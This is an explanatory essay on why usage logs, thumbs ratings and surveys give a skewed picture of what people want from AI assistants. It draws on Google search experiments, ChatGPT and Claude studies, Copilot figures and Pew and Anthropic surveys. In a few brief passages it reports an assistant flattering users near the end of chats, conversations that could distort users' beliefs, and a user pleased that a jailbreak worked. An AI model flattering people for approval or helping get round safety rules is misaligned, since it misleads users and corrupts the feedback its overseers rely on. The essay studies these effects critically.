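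In their registered plan for the experiment, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) calculated how many participants they needed to detect a change in clicks, but not a change in satisfaction. They planned for about 1,500 and ended up with 1,065.

An average can also hide disagreement, since it would not change if the summaries raised satisfaction by a point for a tenth of users and lowered it by a point for another tenth. The survey questions about experience were about Google Search in general, so someone who gives Google four out of five may love the summaries, hate them or have no opinion.

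The result therefore rules out a large average benefit, at least one that people remember. It doesn't support the headline of Radsch's article, that the summaries "Give Users Nothing". A benefit too small for this survey to detect could still add up to a lot across 2 billion people. But it would be hard to argue that most users strongly want a feature when they don't notice its absence for two weeks.

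### People who left AI Mode

The survey could detect a large effect. People in the AI Mode group rated their overall satisfaction 1.14 points lower than the control group did, the quality of information 1.15 points lower, and the ease of finding it 0.87 points lower. Across all searches, they clicked through to outside websites 0.36 times per search, compared with 0.53 in the control group.

Many people in the AI Mode group didn't stay to be surveyed. They uninstalled the extension much more often than people in the other groups, and some installed a different extension that added the code "udm=14" to their searches, which makes Google show plain web links. Agarwal and Sen counted anyone who installed it as a dropout. Because of these losses, they treat the AI Mode results as exploratory.

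The people who disliked AI Mode most were probably the most likely to leave, so the true average is probably even lower than the survey suggests. A company's own data would be skewed in the same way, because a log from the end of the experiment would contain the people who had put up with AI Mode, and their activity would look like acceptance.

A second experiment, by Stephanie Wang, Jeffrey Gleason and three others, supports the first (summarised in Lazuk 2026, *Examining New Research*). Among 1,100 people, removing Google's AI features raised the share of searches that led to an outside website by 8.8 percentage points, while sending people to AI Mode lowered it by 18.8 points. AI Mode also lowered satisfaction and trust. People in AI Mode had fewer search sessions but spent more time on each. A company that took time per session as a sign of enjoyment would have concluded that people liked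 AI Mode better than ordinary search.

### What Google has said

Google has defended its AI features mostly with claims about clicks. Radsch reports that Liz Reid, Google's head of Search, said in 2025 that the volume of clicks to websites was stable and their quality had risen, but did not publish the data. According to PPC Land, Reid had earlier called the clicks that follow an AI Overview "higher-quality clicks".

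If the summaries mainly removed pointless visits, the remaining visits should have been longer and fewer people should have left at once. Agarwal and Sen found no such difference in either measure, which is good evidence against the claim about quality, at least for desktop users in early 2026.

The claim about volume is harder to test. Total clicks can stay level while clicks per search fall, if people search more or more people search. Google also credits AI search with more queries in the post that Radsch cites. In the April draft, people who saw the summaries made 98 searches each over the two weeks, about five more than people who didn't. But the margin of error is wide enough that hiding the summaries might have reduced searches by as many as 22 per person or increased them by as many as 12. The experiment therefore can't rule out that the summaries make people search somewhat more.

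The experiment shows that any extra searching didn't make up for the lost clicks. On the searches that triggered a summary, people who saw it made about 16 clicks each to outside websites over the two weeks, while people who didn't made between 23 and 24. Google's total clicks could still be stable if its number of users grew, so its statement and the experiment may both be accurate.

### Who is in a log study?

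People open ChatGPT on purpose, so its logs are less affected by exposure users didn't ask for, but researchers leave some people out. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) uses OpenAI's own records to describe the largest chatbot of its time. By July 2025, it had 700 million weekly users, who sent 18 billion messages a week. The researchers sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations. To protect privacy, an AI model sorted the messages by topic and nobody read them.

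The sample covers only the Free, Plus and Pro plans, so it excludes business and university accounts. It also excludes deleted conversations, banned or closed accounts, and users who were logged out, gave their age as under 18, or had refused to let OpenAI train on their chats.

Some of these exclusions are sensible for privacy, but they affect what the results describe. Chatterji and colleagues report that 73% of messages in June 2025 were unrelated to work, or about 1.9 billion a day. The total message count is exact and covers everyone on the consumer plans, but the 73% comes from the sample. The 1.9 billion figure therefore depends on work making up the same share of messages for people who refused training as for people who didn't.

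The exclusions could matter more for rare and private topics. In the sample, 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one message in ten is missing because of a deletion or a refusal, and that 10% of the missing messages are about these topics. The true share would be 2.7%, about 40% higher. The three biggest topics, practical guidance, seeking information and writing, together make up nearly 80% of the sample, so a gap of this size could not change their combined share much.

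#### Counting messages or counting people

For some analyses, the study uses a smaller group of about 130,000 users and samples their messages in two ways. One sample has 1.58 million messages and represents each user in proportion to how much they write. The other takes up to six messages from each user.

Suppose nine people send ten messages each, none about programming, and a tenth sends 210, all about programming. By volume, 70% of messages are about programming. Counting at most six messages per user lowers the figure to 10%, which is also the share of people who program. A company should use the 70% figure to decide how many servers it needs for programming requests, but the 10% figure is much closer to describing what its typical user does. Users still don't count equally under the limit, because someone who has sent only one message counts a sixth as much as someone who has sent six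 or more.

The study reports shares of messages and shares of users, which are easy to confuse. Nearly half of all messages from adults came from people under 26, but that doesn't mean nearly half of adult users were that young. Among active users whose first names suggest a gender, 48% had typically masculine names. This is a share of users, regardless of how much each of them wrote.

#### Programming on ChatGPT and on Claude

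Chatterji and colleagues found that only 4.2% of ChatGPT messages were about programming. They contrast this with a study of Claude by Handa and colleagues (2025), where programming made up 33% of work-related conversations. Because the Claude figure leaves out conversations unrelated to work, the two percentages don't show that Claude's users program eight times as much.

But the 4.2% for programming is a share of all ChatGPT messages, while Claude's 33% is a share of work-related conversations only. In June 2025, 27% of ChatGPT messages were about work, so even if every programming message was for work, programming would make up at most about 16% of work messages. Claude's 33% is about twice that share, compared with about eight times the original 4.2%. The studies also classify work differently, and one counts messages while the other counts conversations. Chatterji and colleagues plausibly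 attribute part of the difference to who uses each product, but we can't tell from these two figures how large that part is.

The comparison shows that neither company's logs represent AI users in general. It doesn't show that ChatGPT users care less about programming, since they may use another tool for it. It also doesn't show what share of people would want an assistant that is good at programming.

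### Installed, opened and paid for

Microsoft's Copilot shows how much the choice of measure matters for a default-on assistant. Starting in 2023, Microsoft built it into the Windows 11 taskbar, Edge, Notepad and Office, and switched it on by default. The Next Web's *Only 3.3 per cent of users pay for Copilot*, from spring 2026, reports roughly 450 million Microsoft 365 seats and 15 million paying Copilot subscribers. A seat is a licence for one person, which an employer often buys.

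The 450 million figure measures how many people Microsoft can show Copilot to. Their employers wanted Word, Excel and email, so the number would be much the same even if all 450 million people disliked Copilot.

Payment is stronger evidence that somebody wants the product, but people can want it without paying for it. The Next Web takes the 3.3% to suggest that most users don't find Copilot useful enough to pay for or would rather avoid it. But the paid version costs $30 per user per month, and the figure doesn't distinguish a person who would pay $10 from one who would pay nothing. Users also have a free version, Copilot Chat, which may be all they need. And where the employer pays, some employees who want Copilot may not get it, and others may have a subscription they never asked for.

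Active use lies somewhere in between, depending on how Microsoft defines it. In April 2026, Microsoft gave home users a simple way to uninstall the Copilot app and gave companies a setting that removes it from employees' computers. The company setting works only if the employee didn't install the app themselves and hasn't opened it in the past 28 days. This rule usefully distinguishes an app that someone chose to install from one that was installed for them. But a single launch during those 28 days prevents the setting from removing the app, even if the person opened it by accident or out of curiosity.

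A better measure would be how many people who had the app by default came back to it repeatedly for the same kind of task. That would still show only that Copilot was useful to them once they had it. To learn whether they would have chosen it, Microsoft would have to look at how many people who started without it installed it, or how many reinstalled it after it was removed.

### When logs are the better evidence

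Logs are often more reliable than surveys because they record what people did, whereas surveys depend on memory and honesty. Zao-Sanders (2025) concluded from posts on Reddit, Quora and elsewhere that therapy and companionship were the most common use of generative AI. Chatterji and colleagues, however, found that relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages, and role play and games 0.4%. Including the excluded conversations could raise these shares, but hardly enough to make these uses the most common. People probably post about uses that moved or surprised them, not routine ones such as rewriting an email.

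In the AI Overviews experiment, the summaries cut people's clicks by about 40%. Almost nobody could have reported this in a survey, because they didn't know anything had changed.

Logs are reliable evidence of behaviour when they include the people in question and the researchers count the right unit. They can also show a feature's effects if users are randomly assigned to receive it. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) uses logs from The Washington Post, which showed AI answers above the search results on its website to 10,922 randomly chosen readers and ordinary results to another 26,639. The groups differed slightly before the test, but adjusting for this barely changed the findings. Google and Microsoft could run such tests on millions of users, and Agarwal said he assumed Google already had.

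Even a perfect experiment of this kind measures what people do with a feature. Logs can show whether people want it only if users know how to avoid it, can do so without much difficulty, and are recorded when they do. The AI Mode groups came close to meeting these conditions. Some participants looked for software to restore their old search page, which strongly suggests they disliked the new one. In the second experiment, AI Mode raised the use of rival search engines by 11.2 percentage points. The researchers could see people moving to Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo, but Google's own search logs would have shown only that these people searched less.

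## Who rates answers, and who stays silent?

Ratings show what people think of an answer more directly than clicks do, but they are scarce. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), a paper on training a chatbot with users' heart reactions, describes such feedback as "inherently sparse". The makers of the big consumer assistants don't publish how often users rate answers. Cooper and Zafiroglu point out in *Constraining Participation* (2024) that outsiders can't even find out how many ChatGPT users have sent feedback.

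For *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied nine weeks of logs from an assistant for Google's own programmers. They picked 372 people at random from those who had made more than ten requests. These people rated about 200 of their roughly 36,000 exchanges with the assistant, or 0.6%. The ratings came from about 120 conversations, so at most about 120 people rated anything, and at least two-thirds of the sample gave no rating in nine weeks.

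Programmers at work may rate more or less often than people using a chatbot at home, but asking people about their rating habits can be far more misleading. Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, and 76% said they had used the thumbs buttons. Of those, 53% said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. But the survey mostly reached people who rate, because it recruited on AI forums and through a paid survey site, where respondents had to have used chatbots and given feedback.

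The survey is more useful for comparing users. Daily users were more likely to use the thumbs buttons, and people who had worked with AI tools before were more likely to write comments, though both links were weak. Among 78 people who hadn't given feedback, the most common reason was not knowing they could (35%).

### How a million ratings can mislead

A low rating rate would do little harm if the raters were a random sample. Suppose an assistant gives 100 million answers and 80% of them satisfy the user. If satisfied users rate 0.9% of the time and dissatisfied users 1.4%, the company receives 720,000 thumbs-up and 280,000 thumbs-down, or 72% approval. That is eight percentage points too low, while the usual margin of error for a sample this size is about 0.1 points.

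In this example, the ratings are missing not at random. The ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down equals the true ratio of satisfied to dissatisfied users multiplied by the ratio of their rating rates. Here that is 4 × (0.9 / 1.4), or about 2.57.

The company can't calculate from the ratings what share of answers satisfied people, because it doesn't know how often satisfied and dissatisfied users rate answers. It would get the same million ratings if only 60% of answers satisfied people, with satisfied users rating 1.2% of the time and dissatisfied users 0.7%.

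The problem would be easier if the chance of a rating depended only on something the company can see. If people rated programming answers more often than cooking answers, but satisfied and dissatisfied users rated equally often within each topic, the company could calculate approval for each topic and weight it by that topic's share of all answers. Statisticians call this case "missing at random", although the missing ratings do follow a pattern. In the example above, satisfied and dissatisfied users asking the same kind of question differ in how often they rate answers, so sorting by topic doesn't help.

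Biased ratings can still show which of two versions of an assistant is better, as long as people's rating habits stay the same. If a new version satisfied 82% of users, approval would rise from 72% to about 75%. But a new version can change those habits. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on improving a chat system already in public use, reports that users often skip the thumbs-up when the assistant asks a clarifying question and save it for the final answer. If the new version asked more questions and the rating rate among satisfied users fell from 0.9% to 0.75%, approval would drop to 71%, even though more people were satisfied.

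Users of the same system also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the assistant was often flattering them or wishing them good night, so it is hard to tell how much of that approval was for the help they had received.

### Songs people chose to rate

To measure this kind of bias, researchers need opinions that people wouldn't normally volunteer. In *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (2012), Marlin, Zemel and colleagues describe collecting such opinions in 2006 from users of Yahoo's online radio service. Listeners could rate any song from one to five stars while it played. The researchers asked them to rate ten more songs, drawn at random from a list of 1,000, and compared these ratings with those the same people had already given to songs on that list.

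Among the 5,400 listeners in the main analysis, four- and five-star ratings were many times more common for songs they had chosen to rate than for songs drawn at random. A change in taste probably doesn't explain this, because in about 1,700 cases a listener had rated the same song both by choice and when it was drawn at random, and the two ratings agreed well.

About 94% of the listeners said they very often rated songs they loved, compared with 78% for songs they hated and 37% for songs they felt neutral about. When asked directly, 65% said their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it.

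The scores were high partly because listeners chose what to rate, and partly because the service used their ratings to decide what to play, so they heard more of what they liked. Online product reviews combine the same two effects. They often form a J shape, with many five-star reviews, fewer one-star reviews and few in between, because buyers mostly pick products they expect to like and people with lukewarm opinions have little reason to write. Users of an AI assistant probably also learn to bring it the tasks it does well, so even if they rated every answer, the ratings would leave out the tasks they had given up on.

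### Are silent users happier or unhappier?

The songs that people chose to rate made the station look better than randomly chosen songs would have. Researchers disagree about whether voluntary ratings make AI assistants look better or worse than they are.

Cisco researchers Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) argue in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* that silent users are happier than those who give feedback. They write that people are far more likely to respond when something breaks than when something delights them. They cite an AI system in commercial use where 34% of the feedback was positive, but a statistical correction put the true figure at 83%. If the whole gap comes from differences in how often users respond, dissatisfied users were about nine and a half times as likely to give feedback as satisfied ones.

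That is possible, but the 83% is weak evidence. It comes from the authors' own earlier publication of their correction method, which they have tested on simulated feedback that they had biased themselves. Showing that silent users were happier would require asking them.

Other evidence suggests that some silent users are less happy. Nam and colleagues scored the tone of programmers' messages to the assistant over four weeks, then checked who came back in the next four. Those who didn't return had been more negative, though the correlation was only 0.15 and people stop using a tool for many reasons. But the study excluded anyone with ten or fewer requests, so it would have missed anyone who disliked the assistant and gave up after two tries. Cooper and Zafiroglu found that daily ChatGPT users are more likely to rate answers, which also suggests that silent users are less happy, if daily users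 tend to like it.

It is also possible that silent users mostly have mild opinions. ChatGPT users typically give feedback only after extremely good or bad experiences, according to ZenML's *Scaling User Feedback Analysis with LLM-Powered Classification and Clustering* (2026), a software vendor's summary of a talk by an OpenAI employee. Sharma, McCain and colleagues give a similar warning about ratings of Anthropic's Claude in *Who's in Charge?* (2026). They also found that conversations with the potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions became more common in the feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025. One possible explanation they gave was a change in who gives feedback, so even with Anthropic's data they couldn't tell whether Claude's users had changed or only those who rate it.

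These claims conflict less than they seem to because they are about different kinds of silence. Someone who uses an assistant every day and complains when it fails will leave many good answers unrated, so their unrated answers are better than their rated ones. Someone who stops using it after a few bad answers may never rate anything. Unrated answers can therefore be better than average even if many of the people who never rate are less happy than average. A company that raised its figure from 72% to 80% to allow for unrated answers would still know nothing about the people who had left.

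Whether people rate probably also depends on what they get out of it. Yahoo's listeners got more of the music they liked by rating songs they loved. A thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer brings no such reward, while complaining at least lets people vent. If these incentives matter, the song results are good evidence that opinions affect who rates, but not that ratings of AI assistants are too high.

### Reading the next message

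Many people who never press a rating button react in words, by thanking the assistant or telling it what it got wrong. To find such reactions, the ChatGPT usage study used an AI model to read the user's next message after each answer and label the exchange good, bad or unknown. Chatterji and colleagues found that good exchanges outnumbered bad ones by about three to one in late 2024 and by more than four to one in July 2025.

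Among exchanges where the model detected a clear reaction, the ratio of good to bad varied by topic. It was more than 7 to 1 for self-expression, which includes chatting, role play and talking about relationships, 2.7 to 1 for technical help, which includes programming, and 1.7 to 1 for multimedia, which is mostly making and analysing images. ChatGPT may be worse at images, but people may also be more inclined to thank it in a chat about their relationship than when they want a picture changed.

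Judging satisfaction from one message is hard even for people. To test the method, human reviewers labelled 149 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was only 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An appendix to the study compares the model's labels with users' thumbs ratings. This is a sensible check, but it covers only people who press the buttons, so it can't show whether the model correctly judges the satisfaction of people who don't.

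Researchers outside the companies have done similar work on public logs. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of a million conversations with 25 AI models. One of them read 223 conversations in which the user had written more than once, and found feedback in 77. An AI model searching the same conversations flagged 134 passages as feedback. Only 58 matched the hand-labelled cases, though the researchers thought many of the others were debatable.

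Nam and colleagues used an AI model to detect positive or negative tone in messages from Google's programmers. The model detected it in about 8% of messages, more than 13 times the share of exchanges with a thumbs rating. The model agreed with human labels about three-quarters of the time.

The three studies get very different results.

| Conversations | Balance of reactions |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, July 2025 (Chatterji and colleagues) | More than 4 good for each bad |
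| Google's coding assistant, spring 2025 (Nam and colleagues) | About 7 negative for each positive |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M (Don-Yehiya and colleagues) | About 15 negative for each positive |

The subject matter can't explain all of this, since reactions to technical help on ChatGPT were still mostly good. The definitions of feedback probably explain more. Don-Yehiya and colleagues count a user who rephrases a request or asks for clarification as giving negative feedback. These two categories make up 61 of the 92 negative cases they labelled by hand. Without them, 31 negative cases remain against 9 positive ones, about 3.4 to one. OpenAI hasn't published the instructions it gave its model, so outsiders can't check whether the model would count a rephrased request as bad. People trying out 25 different models may also look for mistakes more than ordinary users do.

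Written feedback contains more complaints than thanks because, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues note, correcting an assistant helps the user get a better answer, while thanking it achieves little. So the excess of complaints doesn't show that most people were unhappy.

Feedback is especially common in long conversations. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that feedback made up more than half of what users wrote in the later stages of conversations in LMSYS and WildChat. At Google, conversations with a negative tone lasted about ten exchanges, while neutral ones lasted four. Counting every reaction therefore gives extra weight to people who argue with the assistant at length.

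Positive feedback can also mislead. Liu and colleagues found that requests that led to positive feedback were slightly lower in quality and more toxic than random requests. In one example, a user was pleased because a jailbreak, an attempt to get around the model's safety rules, had worked.

### What a model can't work out for itself

If few people give feedback, a company might use another AI model to judge the unrated answers. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give a reason to doubt that this would replace the missing feedback.

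Researchers took good answers to 500 difficult requests and planted four kinds of error in them, one at a time. For example, they changed a database command to delete all accounts instead of only inactive ones. They then asked two AI models to improve the faulty answers, with and without a message from a simulated user explaining the mistake. With the message, the share of errors fixed rose from 86% to 96% for the larger model and from 49% to 81% for the smaller one.

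They repeated this with feedback from 1,000 real conversations. The larger model resolved the user's complaint in 70% of cases without seeing it and in 89% after seeing it. The smaller model did so in 26% and 53% of cases, respectively. These figures are less certain, because the AI model that judged whether a complaint was resolved often disagreed with a human reviewer.

A message indicating only that something was wrong, which is about as much as a thumbs-down conveys, helped far less than a full explanation. With the bare message, the larger model fixed 3 percentage points more errors than with no feedback, compared with 9 for a full explanation. For the smaller model, the gains were 10 and 32 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from the user's explanation, which a company that collects only thumbs doesn't get even from people who respond.

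The researchers then looked at cases where only the answer written with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked a strong AI judge which of the two answers was better. For the larger model, the judge chose the corrected answer in 55% of the cases with planted errors and 34% of those with real errors. It often preferred an answer that had better style but still contained the mistake. For the smaller model, it chose the corrected answer in 81% of the cases with planted errors. The judge seems to miss the same mistakes that a model of similar ability misses when it tries to improve an answer.

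In earlier research, Liu and colleagues found that using the content of feedback to improve a model helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. They also found that answers rewritten from scratch scored better than answers rewritten with the user's feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues blame the scoring, which an AI model did. The planted errors make this a strong argument, because the researchers knew what the mistake was in those cases. But it doesn't show that all written feedback is good training material, and praise for a jailbreak plainly isn't.

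Some feedback also applies only to the person who wrote it. For example, someone who asks for a pasta recipe may then say it should be vegan, but the next person who asks may want cheese. The researchers used an AI model to select the feedback that should apply to everyone asking the same question, and it kept 48%. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of its decisions. This filter is sensible for factual corrections, but for questions of taste it lets a model determine which wishes are general, and people with unusual needs are the most likely to have theirs set aside.

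### Who is still missing

A user's next message can serve as feedback on an answer only if the user sends one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues started with a million conversations and had about 334,000 left after removing those with a single exchange. A third of the conversations at Google were also too short. Even in longer conversations, the last answer gets no reply, though it may have solved the problem or made the user give up.

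A company can't learn what silent users think by treating their silence as disapproval. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a satisfied user who doesn't copy the answer. If the company counts copying as approval and everything else as disapproval, it will record that user as dissatisfied. Some answers also draw more reactions than others, whatever their quality. People are more likely to copy a finished email than advice about whether to send it.

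People who refuse to let a company train on their chats can also be missing from its feedback. ZenML reports that OpenAI got two to three times as much feedback by inferring reactions from what users wrote and did, but that it sampled only users who allow training.

If a user who has opted out of training presses thumbs-down, OpenAI may still train on that conversation, and Google and Anthropic have similar exceptions. People who know this and care about privacy therefore have a reason never to rate answers. Those who opt out but still rate are more likely to be unaware of the rule, or not to mind it.

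The rule also skews which conversations reach training. Suppose 1,000 people allow training and 1,000 refuse, and each person has 100 conversations and rates 2% of them, the share at Google. Each group produces 2,000 rated conversations, so the ratings represent both equally. But the company can train on all 100,000 conversations from the people who allow it and only the 2,000 rated ones from those who refuse. The people who refuse therefore supply about 2% of the conversations available for training.

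Those 2,000 aren't typical of the refusers' conversations either. Suppose each conversation has one answer, both groups are satisfied 80% of the time, and dissatisfied users are more likely to rate, as in the earlier example. Then 80% of the conversations available for training from people who allow training would be satisfactory, but only 72% of those from refusers would be. The company could wrongly conclude that people who care about privacy are harder to please.

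## Do willing users hold different values from other people?

Leaving out non-users distorts an average only if they would have answered differently. When a company averages only users' answers, the error equals the share of people who aren't users multiplied by the gap between the two groups. About half of American adults use chatbots, so if users and non-users are 16 percentage points apart on a question, the users' average is off by about 8 points. Because the gap can vary by question, the same data can be badly wrong on one question and nearly right on another.

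### Putting the same questions to everyone

Anthropic (2026) asked users and non-users the same questions in the first wave of its Public Record, a survey of 51,993 people in the US. YouGov, a polling firm, ran the survey in its online panel between November 1 and December 11, 2025. It set quotas within each state for age, gender, education and race or ethnicity. The answers were then weighted to match the US population aged 16 and over on those traits and on state.

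The national margin of error is just 0.6 points, but that covers only random sampling error. The weights don't adjust for internet use or attitudes to technology, and people who are never online can't join an online panel. The survey's non-users are therefore people who don't use AI but do answer questionnaires online. People who are offline may differ from AI users in their views more than these non-users do.

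To measure fears, the survey asked people which of 20 possible harms concerned them personally, then had them rate their worry on a five-point scale. Anthropic counted everyone at the second point ("somewhat worried") or above as worried, so mild and severe worry counted the same.

| Question | Frequent users | Everyone surveyed | Error from asking only those users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried about job loss | 54% | 64% | 10 points too low |
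| Worried about cognitive dependency | 46% | 56% | 10 points too low |
| Want government involved in AI | 74% | 71% | 3 points too high |

The frequent users in the first two rows use AI at work every day. Among people who don't use AI at all, 70% worried about job loss. Among people who never use AI at work, some of whom may use it at home, 62% worried about cognitive dependency, which means losing the ability to think for oneself. On dependency, the error changes which side has the majority, because most Americans have some worry about it and most daily users at work don't.

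The third row covers people who use AI every day both at work and in their personal lives, whom Anthropic calls integrated users. They made up about 6% of the public, and 2,717 of them answered the survey. They trusted every institution on the list, including AI companies, more than the public did. Only 15% of all Americans said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about the technology. Integrated users were also much less likely to say that AI development should slow down or stop.

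Yet integrated users wanted government involvement at nearly the same rate as everyone else. With 2,717 people, their figure has a margin of error of about 1.7 points, so the three-point difference may be real but is small. The question is also broad enough that people who want very different policies could say yes. But the agreement is more convincing because integrated users also gave almost the same answers as the public when asked how heavily the government should be involved in eight specific areas, including privacy, child safety and national security.

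These groups don't exactly match the willing, passive and refusing users of a default-on assistant. Someone whose employer requires them to use AI every day might switch it off given the choice. Integrated users are probably closer to willing users, because they also use AI in their own time. They use it so often that they make up more of a company's data than 6% suggests.

### What Claude users say without a list

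In December 2025, Anthropic also invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to be interviewed about AI, and 80,508 people in 159 countries accepted within a week. A version of Claude interviewed them in 70 languages, asking each person a fixed set of questions and choosing its own follow-ups. Claude also sorted the answers into categories, as Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* describes.

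The main question about hopes was "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" Claude assigned each person to one main category. The largest was professional excellence (19%), which meant handing over routine tasks to concentrate on better work. Personal transformation and life management followed at about 14% each, then more free time (11%) and financial independence (10%). Only 9% mainly wanted AI to solve large problems such as disease or poverty.

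The interviewer then asked how AI might develop in ways that went against the person's vision or values. An answer could fall into several categories, and people raised 2.3 concerns on average. The most common concern was unreliability (27%), followed by jobs and the economy (22%), loss of human autonomy (22%) and cognitive atrophy (16%), which is close to what the Public Record calls dependency.

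In the interviews, 22% of Claude users raised jobs, while 64% of Americans in the Public Record worried about job loss. Most of the difference probably comes from how the two studies asked. The Public Record used a list, which reminds people of worries they wouldn't have brought up, while the interviews used an open question, which captures only what comes to mind. People in the Public Record who used AI at work every day saw the same list as everyone else, and 54% of them worried about job loss. Nationality doesn't explain the difference either, since about 25% of the North American interviewees raised jobs or the economy.

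The hopes are just as hard to compare. In the Public Record, 48% of Americans put curing diseases among their top three hopes from a list of 17. This doesn't show that the public is five times as altruistic as Claude users, because the interviewer asked Claude users what AI would do "for you", which points towards personal wishes, and each user was counted under only one hope, even if they wanted both a shorter working day and a cure for cancer.

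Even within the interviews, the figures depend on which answers Claude classified. When asked about their concerns, 27% of people mentioned unreliability, but 37% described it as a harm somewhere in the interview. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) warns that its measures are based on what people happened to mention, and that Claude's guesses about their occupation or career stage could be wrong.

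Anthropic acknowledges that the participants were active users who had already found value in Claude, and that asking about hopes first may have encouraged positive answers. Hybrid Horizons' *What do you want from AI?*, which discusses the study's appendix, reports that 97.6% of people gave a substantive answer about their hopes and 88.1% about their concerns. People may have had fewer concerns, or may have been getting tired. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* adds that the company running the study also made the interviewer. Some people may have been reluctant to criticise Claude when it was the interviewer, though others may have found it easier to be frank with a machine.

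The interviews are best at showing the range of what users care about and the reasons they give. They are poor evidence of how users differ from other people, because nobody interviewed non-users in the same way.

### Who stays away from chatbots, and why?

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, gives a fuller picture of non-users. Pew recruits its panel mostly by writing to randomly chosen addresses. It interviews some members by phone and weights its results for frequency of internet use, so the survey should represent people who are rarely online better than the Public Record does. But the response rate was only 3%, counting everyone lost since recruitment.

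Pew found that 49% of adults used chatbots and 24% used them daily. Use differed greatly by age and income but hardly at all by political party.

| Group | Use chatbots |
|---|---|
| Aged 18–29 | 66% |
| Aged 30–49 | 61% |
| Aged 50–64 | 42% |
| Aged 65 and over | 23% |
| Lower income | 41% |
| Upper income | 66% |
| Republicans and those who lean Republican | 49% |
| Democrats and those who lean Democratic | 50% |

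More people encounter AI when it is on by default. In the same survey, 60% said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results. Even if every chatbot user reads them, at least 11% of adults read the summaries without using a chatbot. Google's data therefore covers some people who give chatbot companies no feedback.

Pew Research Center's *Why don’t people use chatbots?* (2026) asked non-users about five possible reasons. Lack of interest was a major reason for 60%, concern about how companies would use their personal information for 54%, and distrust of the answers for 45%. Not knowing how to use a chatbot was a major reason for 29%, and fear of other people's judgement for 3%.

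People who simply aren't interested in chatbots may also tick privacy on a list of reasons because it sounds sensible. But if the answers are roughly right, about 28% of American adults avoid chatbots at least partly because of privacy (54% of the 51% who don't use them). Chatbot companies have no usage data from these people.

Two-thirds of non-users said they were unlikely to use a chatbot in the next year, but 21% thought it at least somewhat likely and 12% weren't sure. Some non-users would presumably leave a default-on assistant switched on, and a few might come to like it.

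These reasons may not hold outside the US. In countries where internet access is slow or expensive, cost could matter more than privacy, but Pew didn't include cost among its five reasons. Anthropic interviewed people in many such countries, but only those who already used Claude. About 18% of interviewees in Sub-Saharan Africa had no concerns about AI, compared with 8% in North America. Anthropic notes that the Sub-Saharan interviewees may be unusually enthusiastic early adopters, so the figure is weak evidence of what non-users there think.

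### Why are frequent users less worried?

The gap in worry may exist because people who worry less are more likely to take up AI, because using AI reassures people, or because traits such as age, sex and education influence both worry and AI use.

#### Age, sex and education

This explanation is the weakest of the three, at least for worry about jobs. Integrated users tend to be young and college-educated, but both traits go with more worry. In the Public Record, people with postgraduate degrees were nearly 10 points more worried about job loss than people with no education beyond high school. In Pew's February survey, 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. The gap might well grow if the researchers compared users and non-users of the same age and education.

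Daily users are more likely to be men, but this explains very little of the difference in views between users and non-users. Pew found that 27% of men and 20% of women used chatbots daily. In a population with equal numbers of men and women, women would make up about 43% of daily users and 51% of non-users. Women were also 10 points more likely to say that AI is advancing too quickly. Multiplying this 10-point difference by the 8-point difference in the share of women gives less than one point, compared with a 16-point gap in worry about job loss.

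Income could explain somewhat more. Among upper-income adults, 24% expected AI to affect them badly, compared with 32% of lower-income adults. But even if daily users had an upper-income share 30 percentage points higher than non-users, and a lower-income share 30 points lower, income would account for only 2.4 points of the gap. These calculations are rough because they use answers to Pew's questions to explain a gap that Anthropic measured with different ones.

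#### Different people take up AI

Nearly two-thirds of integrated users described themselves as quick to take up new technology, either ahead of most people or as soon as they could tell it would be useful. Among the general public, 30% did. Most of these early adopters were probably like this before chatbots existed, and Anthropic thinks their outlook probably explains why integrated users worry less. The reasons non-users gave Pew for staying away, such as distrust of AI's answers and fear for their privacy, also fit this explanation.

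The Public Record also reports how much disruption people expected to feel if AI became unavailable the next day. Roughly a fifth of those who worried about dependency expected significant disruption, compared with roughly a third of those who didn't worry. Anthropic concludes that people mostly fear dependency before they become dependent. The figures could mean that people who fear dependency avoid relying on AI, but they could also mean that people stop worrying about dependency as they become dependent.

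#### Using AI changes people's minds

Anthropic suggests that hands-on experience may reduce worry about jobs, because people either learn to use AI to support their work or discover its limits. Pew's trends seem to contradict this. Chatbot use rose from 33% of adults in 2024 to 49% in 2026, although Pew changed the wording of the question between the two surveys. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* reports that the share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 64% to 71% over the same two years. Among adults under 30, the share who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 39% to 55%.

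The trends show that using AI doesn't keep people from growing more worried, but they can't show that it has no reassuring effect. Even if using AI caused the whole 16-point gap in worry about job loss, a 16-point increase in the share of users would reduce average worry by only about 2.6 points. News of layoffs or of more capable models could easily outweigh that.

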